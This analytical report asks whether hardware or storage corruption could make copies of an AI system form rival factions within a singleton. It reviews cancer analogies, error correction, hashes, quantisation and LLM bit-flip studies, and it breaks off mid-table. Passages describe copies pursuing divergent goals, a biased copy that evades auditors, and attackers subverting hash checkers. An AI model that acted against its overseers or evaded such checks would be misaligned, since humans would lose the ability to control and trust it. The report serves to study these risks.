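# Whether weight corruption is the relevant source of variation among copies of AI systems

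## What it would take for a copy of an AI system to turn against the rest

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom called it an open question whether a singleton will ever form, but thought it more likely than not.

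A singleton could consist of many copies of a single AI system. Developers already run AI systems this way. They train one model, store it as a file, and start as many running copies, or instances, from that file as the work demands. If a population of copies held supreme power, its unity would depend on the copies pursuing the same goal, or at least on none of them working against it. Defection would begin when some copies acted against the singleton in pursuit of a different goal.

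Copying error is the obvious explanation for a copy that turns against the rest, because living bodies have this problem. The cells of a body descend from one genome, pick up mutations, and occasionally become cancerous. Similarly, a hardware fault might alter one copy's weight file and its goal along with it. Whether this explanation is right depends on what a copy consists of and what a change to it would have to do to split a singleton.

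### Why copies might hold together, and why they might not

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that copies of a mind could stay united. It concerns emulations, software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain, but much of its reasoning applies to any mind that can be saved as a file. Every copy made from a saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the state's owners can learn about all the copies by exhaustively testing some of them, in staged situations and by direct inspection. Once they find a state they trust, they can copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force.

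Shulman worried that copies' values might change in response to the different experiences they have after they start. He proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Damage to the saved state is not part of his argument.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) takes the opposite view, that any would-be singleton splits from within. The essay describes two data centres of one AI, "us-west" and "us-east", that end up in armed disagreement. It argues that a large agency has to divide its labour, and that the divisions acquire practical interests that clash even where their ultimate values agree. A hegemon has no outside enemy to force them back together. Most of the evidence comes from human minds and states, which is a weakness, since no state has had officials who all started from one saved and tested mind. The mechanism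 still deserves attention because it requires no corruption, as two data centres with identical files could come into conflict over their different positions.

Identical copies can conflict from the first moment. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years, notes that human goals are partly agent-relative, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. Two copies of one human brain would each pursue *its own* happiness. A goal such as "keep myself running" would have the same effect in an AI system, even if the copies' weights were identical.

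A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can also contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. He thought it might stay stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. So a difference in goals among copies could contribute to a split but would not be enough to cause one.

### The parts of a copy

All copies of an AI system share a file of weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine how a neural network responds to an input. A working agent includes more than the weights, though people often speak as if they were the whole system. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. For coding agents, it uses "scaffolding" only for the system prompt (the standing instructions),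 the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. A wider sense of "scaffolding" covers both, along with permissions and safeguards, and is better suited to comparing copies.

The remaining two parts are the context, which is the text that the model receives or has produced in its current run, and persistent memory, which consists of notes or files that an agent writes in one run and reads in a later one. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) represents most of this as a formal state with four components: the current context, the memory store, a set of policy flags and the documents retrieved for the present step. The formalism shows that a stored memory has no effect until the system retrieves it into the context. In the paper's example, an assistant's identity includes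 a concern for privacy, but that concern is inactive during any decision for which the system doesn't retrieve the text about privacy. Two copies with the same memory store can therefore behave differently if only one of them retrieves a given memory.

A model's output depends on its weights and on all the text that reaches it at a given moment. The scaffolding is the code that turns this output into action. A checksum is a short number computed from a file; if the file changes, the number almost certainly changes too. A matching checksum on the weight file confirms that the weights are unchanged, but it doesn't check the text or the scaffolding.

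| Part of a copy | What it holds | Does a checksum on the weight file cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Yes, as stored; a fault that arises after loading escapes it |
| Scaffolding | System prompt, tools, code, permissions, safeguards | No |
| Context | Text received or produced in the current run | No |
| Persistent memory | Notes and files carried from run to run | No |

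In one documented case, the designers of an agent put all of its persistent identity in the lower three rows. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its designers leave the weights unchanged and keep Ada's identity in a document called the Card, which lists values, voice, ways of reasoning, relationships and rules for escalation. Software inserts the Card into every session and repeats a fixed identity sentence at every call to the model. Rewriting the Card would change the agent's stated values but not the checksum of its weights. This is only one system, and the case doesn't establish how far values written in a prompt can override what training put into the weights.

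Whether two copies differ also depends on what counts as the AI's self. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI character, reports six framings: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and scaffolded system. Two copies of one weights file cannot differ if the weights are the self, but they differ as soon as their prompts do if the self is the scaffolded system. Calling something a copy because it started from the same weights therefore doesn't settle how much else it shares with the others.

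### Cells that cheat

Cancer shows how copying errors can undo a cooperative whole. The review article *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* puts the rate at 2.4 to 3.8 mutations per cell in the first division of the fertilised egg and 0.7 to 1.2 per cell in each later division, so any two cell lineages in an adult body probably differ genetically. Most of these differences have no notable effect, but a few let a cell cheat, which *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines as breaking shared rules in a way that helps the cell survive or reproduce. The paper attributes no strategy to the cell, which cheats by dividing when it should stop, surviving when it should die, taking more than its share of resources, abandoning its specialised work or damaging its surroundings.

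Bodies have evolved defences against cancer, including programmed cell death and redundant checks on cell division. These defences vary in strength across species. Whales and elephants have far more cells than mice, and far more cell divisions in which an error could occur, yet Aktipis and colleagues report that large, long-lived animals get less cancer than those numbers predict. This bears on the AI case because the number of copying errors alone is a poor guide to how often the whole system breaks down.

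A mutated cell becomes dangerous through natural selection. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, now called the Lewontin conditions. Individuals differ in their traits (variation), those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in those traits (inheritance). Lewontin stressed that inheritance needs no particular mechanism, so cultural transmission would serve as well as genes, and he counted tumours as natural selection among cells. Because the conditions are so general, Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, could apply them to AI agents, which might differ in goals, world models and planning ability and might pass these traits on through customisation, design or imitation. Whether selection will shape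 AI systems in this way is disputed.

Whether dissenting copies arise depends on variation, and on inheritance to the extent that a variant has to last. Differences in reproduction matter less than they do among cells in a body. A copy of an AI system does not ordinarily multiply by itself, because whoever controls the file and the computers decides how many copies run. Bostrom also expected that a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function for its population. More importantly, a tumour has to grow before it can do harm, whereas one software update can change ten thousand copies in an afternoon. If the update gives them a shared rival goal, they do not need to outbreed the other copies.

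### Factions, drift and breakdown

Changes in goals can be common to all copies, common to some of them, or peculiar to one. A line of bookkeeping keeps these apart, though goals are not really numbers:

goal of a copy = *G* + *d* + *b* + *e*

Here *G* is the original goal, *d* a shift that every copy has undergone, *b* a shift shared by the copy's own group, and *e* a shift unique to this copy. If only *d* differs from zero, all copies have drifted together. People who cared about the original goal have lost something, perhaps everything, but the copies still share a goal, so the singleton is as united as before and no copy has others to defect from. If *e* dominates, individual copies deviate, each in its own way. Factions arise from *b*, because it gives a group of copies a shift that the others lack. A common-cause change, which alters many copies in the same way at once, produces drift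 if it reaches the whole population and a faction if it reaches only part of it.

The change must also leave the copy able to act on its new goal. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes accidental mistakes from actions optimised to destabilise an institution. A system that shares the institution's goal will sometimes act suboptimally, but only by accident. Redundancy copes well with accidents because they aren't aimed at weak points in the institution's defences, as optimised actions are. A goal variant is a copy that remains competent but systematically pursues something other than the shared goal. It need not be plotting anything, and many variants would be harmless, but any copy that does take optimised action against the rest will be a goal variant.

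A damaged copy might overrate the same option every time, which would make it hard to distinguish from a copy that wants that option. One way to tell them apart is to block the usual route to that option. A copy with a different goal will look for another way to the same end, while a copy with a fixed error will repeat the error or stop.

### Five tests for a source of variation

Hardware corruption, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), altered scaffolding, self-modification and accumulated experience can all make copies differ. The five tests below for comparing these causes were made for this report and are not an established method in the field.

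1. Rate: does the change occur often enough? A change that strikes one copy in a century of operation matters little unless the population is enormous or the change spreads.
2. Coherence: is competence intact while the goal differs? A copy that can no longer plan or conceal does damage without becoming a rival.
3. Inheritance: does the change outlast a reset and pass to successors? Replacement with fresh copies removes whatever exists only in the running copy and reproduces whatever is in the saved state.
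4. Sharing: do enough copies have the change to act together? Copies that diverge in separate directions have no more in common with each other than with the singleton.
5. Detectability: would comparison with the original reveal the change? A singleton that can find a variant early can remove it before it acts.

The tests interact. If ten thousand copies start from a faulty master file before anyone notices, a single fault ends up in all of them, so a low fault rate is no longer reassuring.

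The candidates differ most in whether many copies share the same change. Suppose that each of 101 copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of diverging. The chance that a majority diverges is below one in 10^70, and even then its members would probably want different things. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that a common cause alters 60 of the copies in the same way, a majority with one goal appears on average once in a hundred trials. A majority is not always necessary, since a few copies with the right permissions might be enough. A single goal is not strictly necessary either. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes cheating cells that cooperate with one another, both within a clone and between clones, and copies with rival goals might likewise find an alliance worthwhile.

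### Two defective copies

Suppose a thousand copies of a model assign repair jobs to two workshops, one in the north and one in the south. For one job in ten, the workshops are about equally suitable, and the original model splits those jobs evenly between them. Copy A garbles every tenth answer. Copy B writes flawless answers but favours the northern workshop whenever the two are about equally suitable.

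Ten answers are enough to show that copy A is faulty. It is too incoherent to turn against the other copies. Even three hundred copies like it would only produce a lot of nonsense, without working toward any common goal.

An auditor can detect copy B only by collecting its near-ties and looking for a pattern. A hundred jobs include ten near-ties, and copy B decides all ten in favour of the north. An unbiased copy would do the same by chance once in 1,024 cases, so among a thousand copies about one unbiased copy will look just as suspicious. After two hundred jobs, the probability of such a run by chance is about one in a million, and the case is fairly clear, provided that the auditor knew which jobs were near-ties and thought to check for a northern bias. If copy B favoured the north in only 60 per cent of near-ties, the auditor would need roughly 2,400 jobs for an even chance of detecting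 it, with one false alarm per thousand copies. If three hundred of the thousand copies always favoured the north in near-ties, they would move 1.5 per cent of all jobs northward without giving a single answer that a reviewer could mark as wrong.

How long copy B's preference lasts and whether other copies share it depend on its cause. If a remark earlier in the current run produced it, a restart ends it. If copy B wrote itself a note in persistent memory, the preference returns whenever the system retrieves the note, and any copy that reads the same memory may acquire it. In both cases the checksum of copy B's weight file matches the original. If the cause is a change in the stored weights, every copy started from that file will favour the north, and comparing the file's checksum with the original's would reveal the change before the first job.

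## Errors in storing and copying weights

People worried about copying errors in self-replicating space probes long before anyone ran thousands of copies of an AI system. Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would send out probes that build copies of themselves from the material they find at one star and launch the copies towards others. He thought they could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Since nobody has found such a probe, Tipler concluded that there are no other civilisations. One objection is that the probes would go wrong as they were copied. If that is right, the same might happen to copies of an AI system.

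### Probes that mutate

The worry that self-replicating probes might mutate is as old as the proposal for them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits Michael Arbib with first suggesting such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and Arbib was already asking, "What if they start to mutate?" In 1982 the magazine *Physics Today* printed letters replying to Tipler. One of their points, as summarised in the newsletter Science Frontiers, was that space radiation might alter the probes' programs and memories, and so drastically change their behaviour and objectives. This is almost exactly the copying-error theory of defection, but the summary doesn't explain why random damage would produce a workable new objective more often than a broken program.

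Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote the best-known reply to Tipler, in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they objected that the probes would multiply like a virus, use up a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger their own makers, so sensible civilisations would never build them. This objection does not depend on mutation, because perfect copies would be just as dangerous in this way.

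*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald 2016) gives the fullest argument from error. It starts with ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. An inaccurate ribosome may therefore build an even less accurate one. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy is above a critical threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. Below the threshold, each generation of ribosomes is less accurate than the last until protein production collapses, which is called error catastrophe.

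A probe has a similar problem, because its machines cut, weld and solder the machines of the next probe. In Kowald's toy model, the working condition of the *n*th generation is

S(n) = q^n

where q is a quality parameter below 1. The time needed to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition at which replication stops. Kowald lets each generation lose 5 per cent of its function (q = 0.95), stops replication at 10 per cent (S_d = 0.1) and chooses k so that the first replication takes 500 years. The probes break down after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and a speed of 1 per cent of light's, they never get past 225 light years. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. By the formula, the fortieth generation alone would need almost 15,000 years to build its successor.

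The figure of 225 light years depends heavily on the choice of q. If each generation lost 1 per cent instead of 5, the probes would get about 1,150 light years. To cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in the same short hops, they would have to keep the loss below roughly one part in 8,700 per generation. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. He assumes that living beings have finite lifespans and that resources are always limited. Since more accurate copying takes longer, engineers would then prefer a probe that copies itself quickly to one that can do so for ever. This argument depends on the engineers' priorities, and a singleton that wanted to last would have different ones.

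Copied information has an error threshold too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on self-replicating machines, traces the idea to work that Manfred Eigen did in 1971. In the usual simplified form, an original sequence of L units survives among its mutants only if

σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly u < ln σ / L

Here u is the chance of an error in each unit, (1 − u)^L is the chance that a copy of L units has no errors, and σ is how many times faster the original reproduces than its mutants. Longer sequences require more accurate copying. For a file of 1.6 × 10^13 bits and σ = 2, u would have to stay below about 4 × 10^−14.

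The formula assumes that each copy serves as the template for the next and that only selection removes errors. Neither has to be true of AI weights. An operator can make every copy directly from one master file, so the ten-thousandth copy is no further from the original than the first. The operator can also check each copy and delete any with errors. Even if copies are made from other copies, 70 rounds of doubling are enough to make 10^21 of them.

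Kowald's model and Eigen's formula are also both limited as theories of defection because they describe decay. Kowald's probes get slower and then stop, and a population past Eigen's threshold loses the information that made it work. Decay like this could destroy a singleton without creating an opponent to it.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes and redundant copies of the program can make replication as accurate as the designers like, which would halt evolution. He adds that a mutation would most likely just break the machine. This is a good answer to the letters in *Physics Today*, but it doesn't quite answer Kowald, who stresses that his errors arise in fabrication while the probe's software remains intact, so protecting the software wouldn't prevent them.

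Ellery also argues that 24 generations would be enough to populate the galaxy, which leaves little time for evolution. That figure is based on the number of probes and doesn't account for distance. To cross the galaxy in 24 generations, the probes would need to travel about 4,000 light years per hop, but Ellery's first hops cover 10 light years, taking 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

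*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* distinguishes damaged information, which coding theory deals with, from badly made parts, which measurement, feedback control and quality testing deal with. Robert Freitas's 1980 probe design provided for both. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer with six redundant data caches for the probe's description of itself, along with inspection robots called verifiers. The AI counterpart of a badly made part is a hardware fault that makes a chip calculate wrongly from a perfect weight file. The weight file itself is pure information, so the coding theorists have the stronger argument there.

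### How computers catch a flipped bit

Computers can copy a file exactly because the hardware only has to distinguish between two states. A memory cell that has lost a little of its charge still reads as a 1, and the next refresh restores the full charge. Small deviations therefore disappear at each step, whereas in Kowald's probes they accumulate. The remaining risk is a deviation large enough to turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse.

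The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. The data 1011 contain three 1s, so the parity bit is 1 and the total is four. If any one of the five bits flips, the total becomes odd and the check fails. Parity doesn't reveal which bit flipped, and it misses two flips because they leave the total even.

Error-correcting memory finds the faulty bit by applying several parity checks to overlapping groups. In the seven-bit Hamming code, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits and the other four positions hold data. The checks work as follows:

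- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. Three flips in the same 72 bits can look like one, and the hardware then flips the wrong bit.

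Stronger codes correct more flips. Ellery's example is the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of data in a block of 23 and corrects up to three flips. Three or fewer flips can occur in a block in 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways. There are 4,096 possible messages, and 4,096 × 2,048 is exactly 2^23, the number of all possible blocks. Every block therefore lies within three flips of exactly one encoded message. As a result, a block with four flips always decodes to a wrong message, with no sign of an error.

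A cryptographic hash covers that gap, because it checks the whole file after any repairs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated result. The operator computes the hash of the master file once and stores it safely. Whoever receives a copy computes its hash and compares the two. A mismatch doesn't show where the damage is, but the receiver can delete the bad copy and fetch another as long as a good one exists. An ordinary checksum is used the same way and catches most accidental changes. A cryptographic hash also resists deliberate forgery, since nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

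Majority voting repairs data by keeping three copies of each bit and taking the value that at least two of them share. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p of one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. Voting can also correct mistakes in calculations, which a hash of a file can't reveal.

### Storing weights for a billion years

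*AGI and Lock-in* relies on these methods in its case for long-lived institutions. Repetition is the crudest of them. By the noisy-channel theorem, a fixed proportion of extra bits can make the chance of error as small as one likes, provided the message is long enough. If one bit in a hundred flips at random, storing everything three times adds 200 per cent to the data and still leaves about three wrong bits in ten thousand. The theorem allows codes that add only about 9 per cent and leave practically no errors, and the best current codes come close to this theoretical limit.

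Long calculations need more care, since an early mistake can affect everything after it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a scheme, dating back to John von Neumann, that divides the calculation into parts, runs each part several times on separate hardware, and passes on the most common answer. Each additional run reduces the chance of a wrong majority by a roughly constant factor, so the number of runs per part has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, w. The total computation is then proportional to w log w instead of w. A calculation of 10^24 operations needs twice as many runs per part as one of 10^12, although it is a trillion times longer.

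These results assume that the numbers are discrete, as they are in almost all AI systems today, and that errors are sufficiently independent. The paper treats independence as a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for something like a meteor, which would hit every bit in a computer at once. For large accidents, it proposes storing everything at many distant sites and replacing any site that fails. Large accidents also tend to be noticeable, because somebody sees the cause or the system malfunctions at once, so they are unlikely to leave a subtle mutation that has visible effects only rarely.

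In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who wrote it, how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) free of errors for a billion years with 99 per cent probability. The reply used an assumed rate of 1.5 × 10^−11 flips per bit per day, a figure for ordinary working memory from a programmers' question-and-answer site. It described a hypothetical scheme that stores several copies of each bit and takes a daily majority vote, resetting any copy in the minority. The last column below shows the results of the same method for a weight file of 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

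| Copies of each bit | One petabyte over a billion years | A weight file of 1.6 × 10^13 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 0.4 per cent of the bits never flip | About 240 flips a day |
| 3 | About two million wrong bits | One wrong bit in about 250,000 years |
| 5 | 99.99 per cent chance of no wrong bit | About one chance in five million of any wrong bit in a billion years |

The reply added five sites to guard against larger accidents. If each site fails on one day in a thousand and the operators replace it within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site is working at all times over the billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The scheme also needs a functioning civilisation to supply power and replace worn-out hardware.

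The flip rate is a rough estimate, but the conclusion can hold even if it is far off, because adding copies is so effective. It matters far more that the copies fail independently. Suppose that one flip in a million also flips the same bit in a second copy, perhaps because both are on the same faulty chip. With three copies, the weight file would then acquire a wrong bit about every four years instead of every 250,000 years. Most of the protection comes from keeping the copies physically separate and writing them with separate equipment.

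One reader in the same discussion suggested that a singleton might accept some risk of value drift in return for far more usable storage. The reply was that 25-fold storage would be a heavy burden for all data, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The reply also compared random errors to cancer, since they might split a coordinated civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily defeat. If so, even a singleton that didn't mind its values changing would want to prevent the errors. The reply didn't explain how random errors would produce factions.

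### A hash against 10^21 bad copies

A singleton can tolerate copying errors if it can discard every bad copy before the copy runs. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters stored at 16 bits each, so its file is 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. Suppose also that 10^21 copies are corrupted, each in a different way, and that a checker compares each copy's 256-bit hash with the original's.

There are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible hashes. An accidentally damaged file should match the original's hash with a probability of one in that number. The expected number of corrupted copies that pass is

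10^21 / (1.2 × 10^77) ≈ 10^−56

A 32-bit checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so roughly 230 billion of the corrupted copies would pass. Neither result depends on the length of the file. A machine that hashes one gigabyte per second would finish the file in a little over half an hour, so Kowald's trade-off between speed and accuracy hardly arises here.

The calculation assumes that the damage is accidental. An attacker would have a much better chance of success by replacing the stored hash or tampering with the verifier than by trying to construct a different file with the right hash. The calculation also assumes that the verifier computes the hash and reports the result correctly, but no real verifier is reliable to one part in 10^56. If a hardware fault made it report a false match once in 10^15 comparisons, about a million of the 10^21 corrupted copies would get through.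 The true risk therefore depends almost entirely on factors the calculation leaves out. An operator can reduce it by having two separate machines check every copy.

### What a matching checksum leaves out

A check on the stored file can't detect faults that arise after the computer loads the weights into working memory. Error-correcting memory catches many of these faults, but it doesn't catch wrong results from the arithmetic circuits. Reloading the weights from the file normally corrects a flipped bit.

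A flipped bit in a running copy's memory can spread if somebody makes new copies from that one. Suppose an operator saves a snapshot of the damaged memory, computes a hash of the snapshot and sends it to a thousand machines. All thousand will pass the check, because the reference hash came from the damaged version. They now share a fault that began in one machine, and copies made from them will inherit it, though nobody broke a rule. Checking the snapshot's weights against the hash of the original file would have prevented this. That check is simple while the weights are supposed to stay fixed. If the system goes on learning, however, its weights are supposed to change, and a mismatched hash doesn't show whether they were also damaged.

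A file may also be wrong before anyone hashes it. If training has given the model a goal that its makers didn't intend, or somebody has altered the master file, copies of the wrong file will still match its hash. Good error correction then makes matters worse by preserving the mistake exactly in each copy. The whole population drifts if every copy comes from that master, but if half come from an older, sound one, the population splits into two factions, each of which passes its own checks.

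Someone who subverts a checker can make it accept any altered file, including the same one on ten thousand machines. Random faults in a checker are less dangerous because the corrupted copies they let through have unrelated errors. A second checker helps against sabotage only if the saboteur can't alter both checkers and doesn't control the source of either one's reference hash.

### Copies that are inexact by design

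Operators sometimes make inexact copies on purpose. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so the model takes less memory and often runs faster. Suppose the weights in one part of a network lie between −0.7 and 0.7. A simple four-bit scheme could allow only the values −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.7, and round each weight to the nearest one, so 0.234 becomes 0.2 and 0.26 becomes 0.3. The scheme also stores the step size, here 0.1, because different parts of the network need different step sizes. At four bits per weight, the 2-terabyte model shrinks to about half a terabyte.

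Quantisation introduces small errors into most of the weights, far more of them than any plausible hardware fault would change. The quantised file is expected to have a different hash from the original, so comparing the two hashes cannot show whether the file was also corrupted. An operator can record a new hash for the quantised file, but checking against it only confirms that the quantised copies match one another.

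Quantisation is more interesting than random corruption because all copies of the quantised file have the same rounding errors. If a singleton ran the full model in its data centres and the four-bit version on its robots, all the robots would share any resulting change in behaviour. In the earlier example of repair jobs, suppose the original scores the northern workshop at 5.02 and the southern one at 5.03 for some job. A small shift from rounding could reverse the choice, and would do so in every quantised copy. Across many jobs, such reversals would probably favour neither workshop overall. They could consistently favour one, though, because the same rounding errors affect every decision.

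Only tests of behaviour can show whether quantisation has affected a model's safety. A tester can give the original and quantised versions the same prompts, including harmful requests and chances to exceed their permissions, and compare the answers prompt by prompt. Comparing only overall refusal rates can miss changes. If 30 requests in a thousand go from refusal to compliance and 30 others go the opposite way, the overall rate is unchanged although the model treats 60 requests differently. The tester should also run the original several times on the same prompts and compare its answers, since a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes answer the same prompt differently.

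Distillation departs further from the original. Developers train a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing model's outputs on examples they choose. The new model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so it isn't strictly a copy, although an operator might use it as one. In situations unlike the training examples, the two models may behave differently even if they agreed on everything in training, and all copies of the distilled model will share those differences.

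## Hardware faults in running and training models

Even if every file is checked before a copy starts, two hardware problems remain. A bit can flip in working memory after the weights have loaded, and a chip can get a calculation wrong even with correct inputs. A wrong result that raises no error signal is usually called silent data corruption. If random hardware damage can give a copy a new goal, it has to happen through faults like these. Researchers study them through fault injection, flipping bits on purpose while a model runs and comparing its output with that of an undamaged run.

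### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called float16. One bit gives the sign, five bits give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and ten bits give the mantissa, which fills in the detail. For ordinary values, the number is

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M / 1,024)

where E is the value of the exponent bits (1 to 30) and M is the value of the mantissa bits (0 to 1,023). The number 0.5 has M = 0 and E = 14, or 01110 in binary. A flip changes it as follows:

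| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the 16-bit format FP16, fifteen of the sixteen possible single-bit flips leave it between −0.5 and 1. The remaining flip, in the highest exponent bit, makes it 65,536 times larger.

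*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a number in bfloat16, a related format, and the rule also holds for float16. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Most weights are much smaller than that, so flipping this bit usually makes them far too large. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small weight by 2^128, about 3 × 10^38.

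The effect of a bit flip on a model's answers depends on which bit is flipped. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the intermediate results of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, while it answered yes-or-no questions. Without faults, the model got 84 per cent right. Flips in the highest exponent bit cut this to 63 per cent, while flips in any other position left it above 80 per cent.

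### Faults in a running model

Most single faults have no effect on the output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual instructions on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI calculations. They ran six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, 4,000 times each, with one to eight bit flips per run. On average, 21.7 per cent of runs went wrong with one flip and 85.6 per cent with eight.

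"Wrong" here includes crashes and any output that differs from the correct one by even one token (a word or part of a word). Crashes account for most of the rise. Many GPU instructions calculate memory addresses, and a bad address often stops the program. The figure for eight flips is almost exactly what independent flips would produce (1 − 0.783^8 is about 86 per cent), so these totals show no sign that several faults make one another worse.

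Huang and colleagues measured how much a single bit flip lowers accuracy in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They used thirteen tasks covering reasoning, several languages, mathematics and programming. They ran each question ten times, each time flipping one bit at a random place in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that required a longer written answer.

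These losses are small partly because later layers can correct an error from an earlier one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the flip came early or in the middle of the network, and fell when it came in the last three or four blocks of layers, where few layers remained to correct it. Flips in stored weights did more damage to longer answers than flips in intermediate results, because the model uses the damaged weight again for every token. In programming, the three models' average score was 42.4 per cent without faults, 40.2 per cent when the flip hit an intermediate result while the model was reading the prompt, and 38.2 per cent when it hit a weight.

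Averages can hide rare but severe failures. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for such failures in OPT-125M. They stored its weights at eight bits each and flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of its main weight matrices, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of 500. At a perplexity of 100, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The worst trial reached 6,442.

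In some of the collapsed trials, Liu and Chen found a single bit that could reproduce the collapse by itself. The damaged weights they traced all multiplied the same internal signal, which reached a value of about 6 while neighbouring signals mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same error in a weight therefore did about thirty times as much damage there as it would have done on a neighbouring signal. OPT-125M has 125 million parameters, one eight-thousandth as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier storage example, so the trials don't show how often one bit could ruin a model that large.

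### Fluent nonsense and broken text

Wrong answers that look right are more worrying than a model breaking down, because a breakdown is easy to spot. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random weight bits in models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. They gave the models competition mathematics and programming problems, then sorted the faulty answers by what was wrong with them.

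At the lowest rates, most of the faulty answers were grammatical but contained bad reasoning, such as contradictions, false derivations or loops. As the rate rose in mathematics, some answers mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually most were strings of broken tokens. The change was sharper in programming, where bad reasoning was the main problem up to a rate of one bit in a billion, and all the faulty answers beyond that were broken text.

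The results at the lowest flip rates need some caution. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10^11 bits, so at one flip per trillion bits, only about one trial in eight would contain any flips. Models of this size also get many competition problems wrong on hardware that works perfectly, so some of the bad reasoning was probably ordinary error. At one flip per billion bits, the model would have about 128 flips, which makes hardware faults a more plausible cause.

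Wen and colleagues also list typical error rates of one bit in 10^11 to 10^12 for error-corrected memory in data centres, and one in 10^5 to 10^6 for systems exposed to radiation. A 2-terabyte weight file would have 16 to 160 wrong bits at the data-centre rates and 16 to 160 million at the radiation rates. The letters in *Physics Today* suggested that radiation might give space probes new objectives. A probe running a language model without better protection would have at least a thousand times the error rate at which the programming answers turned into broken text, so the model would be much more likely to become incoherent than to acquire new objectives.

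Taken together, the experiments on running models produced four kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | What an observer would see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The same output as without the fault | 78 per cent of single-flip runs in Chai and colleagues |
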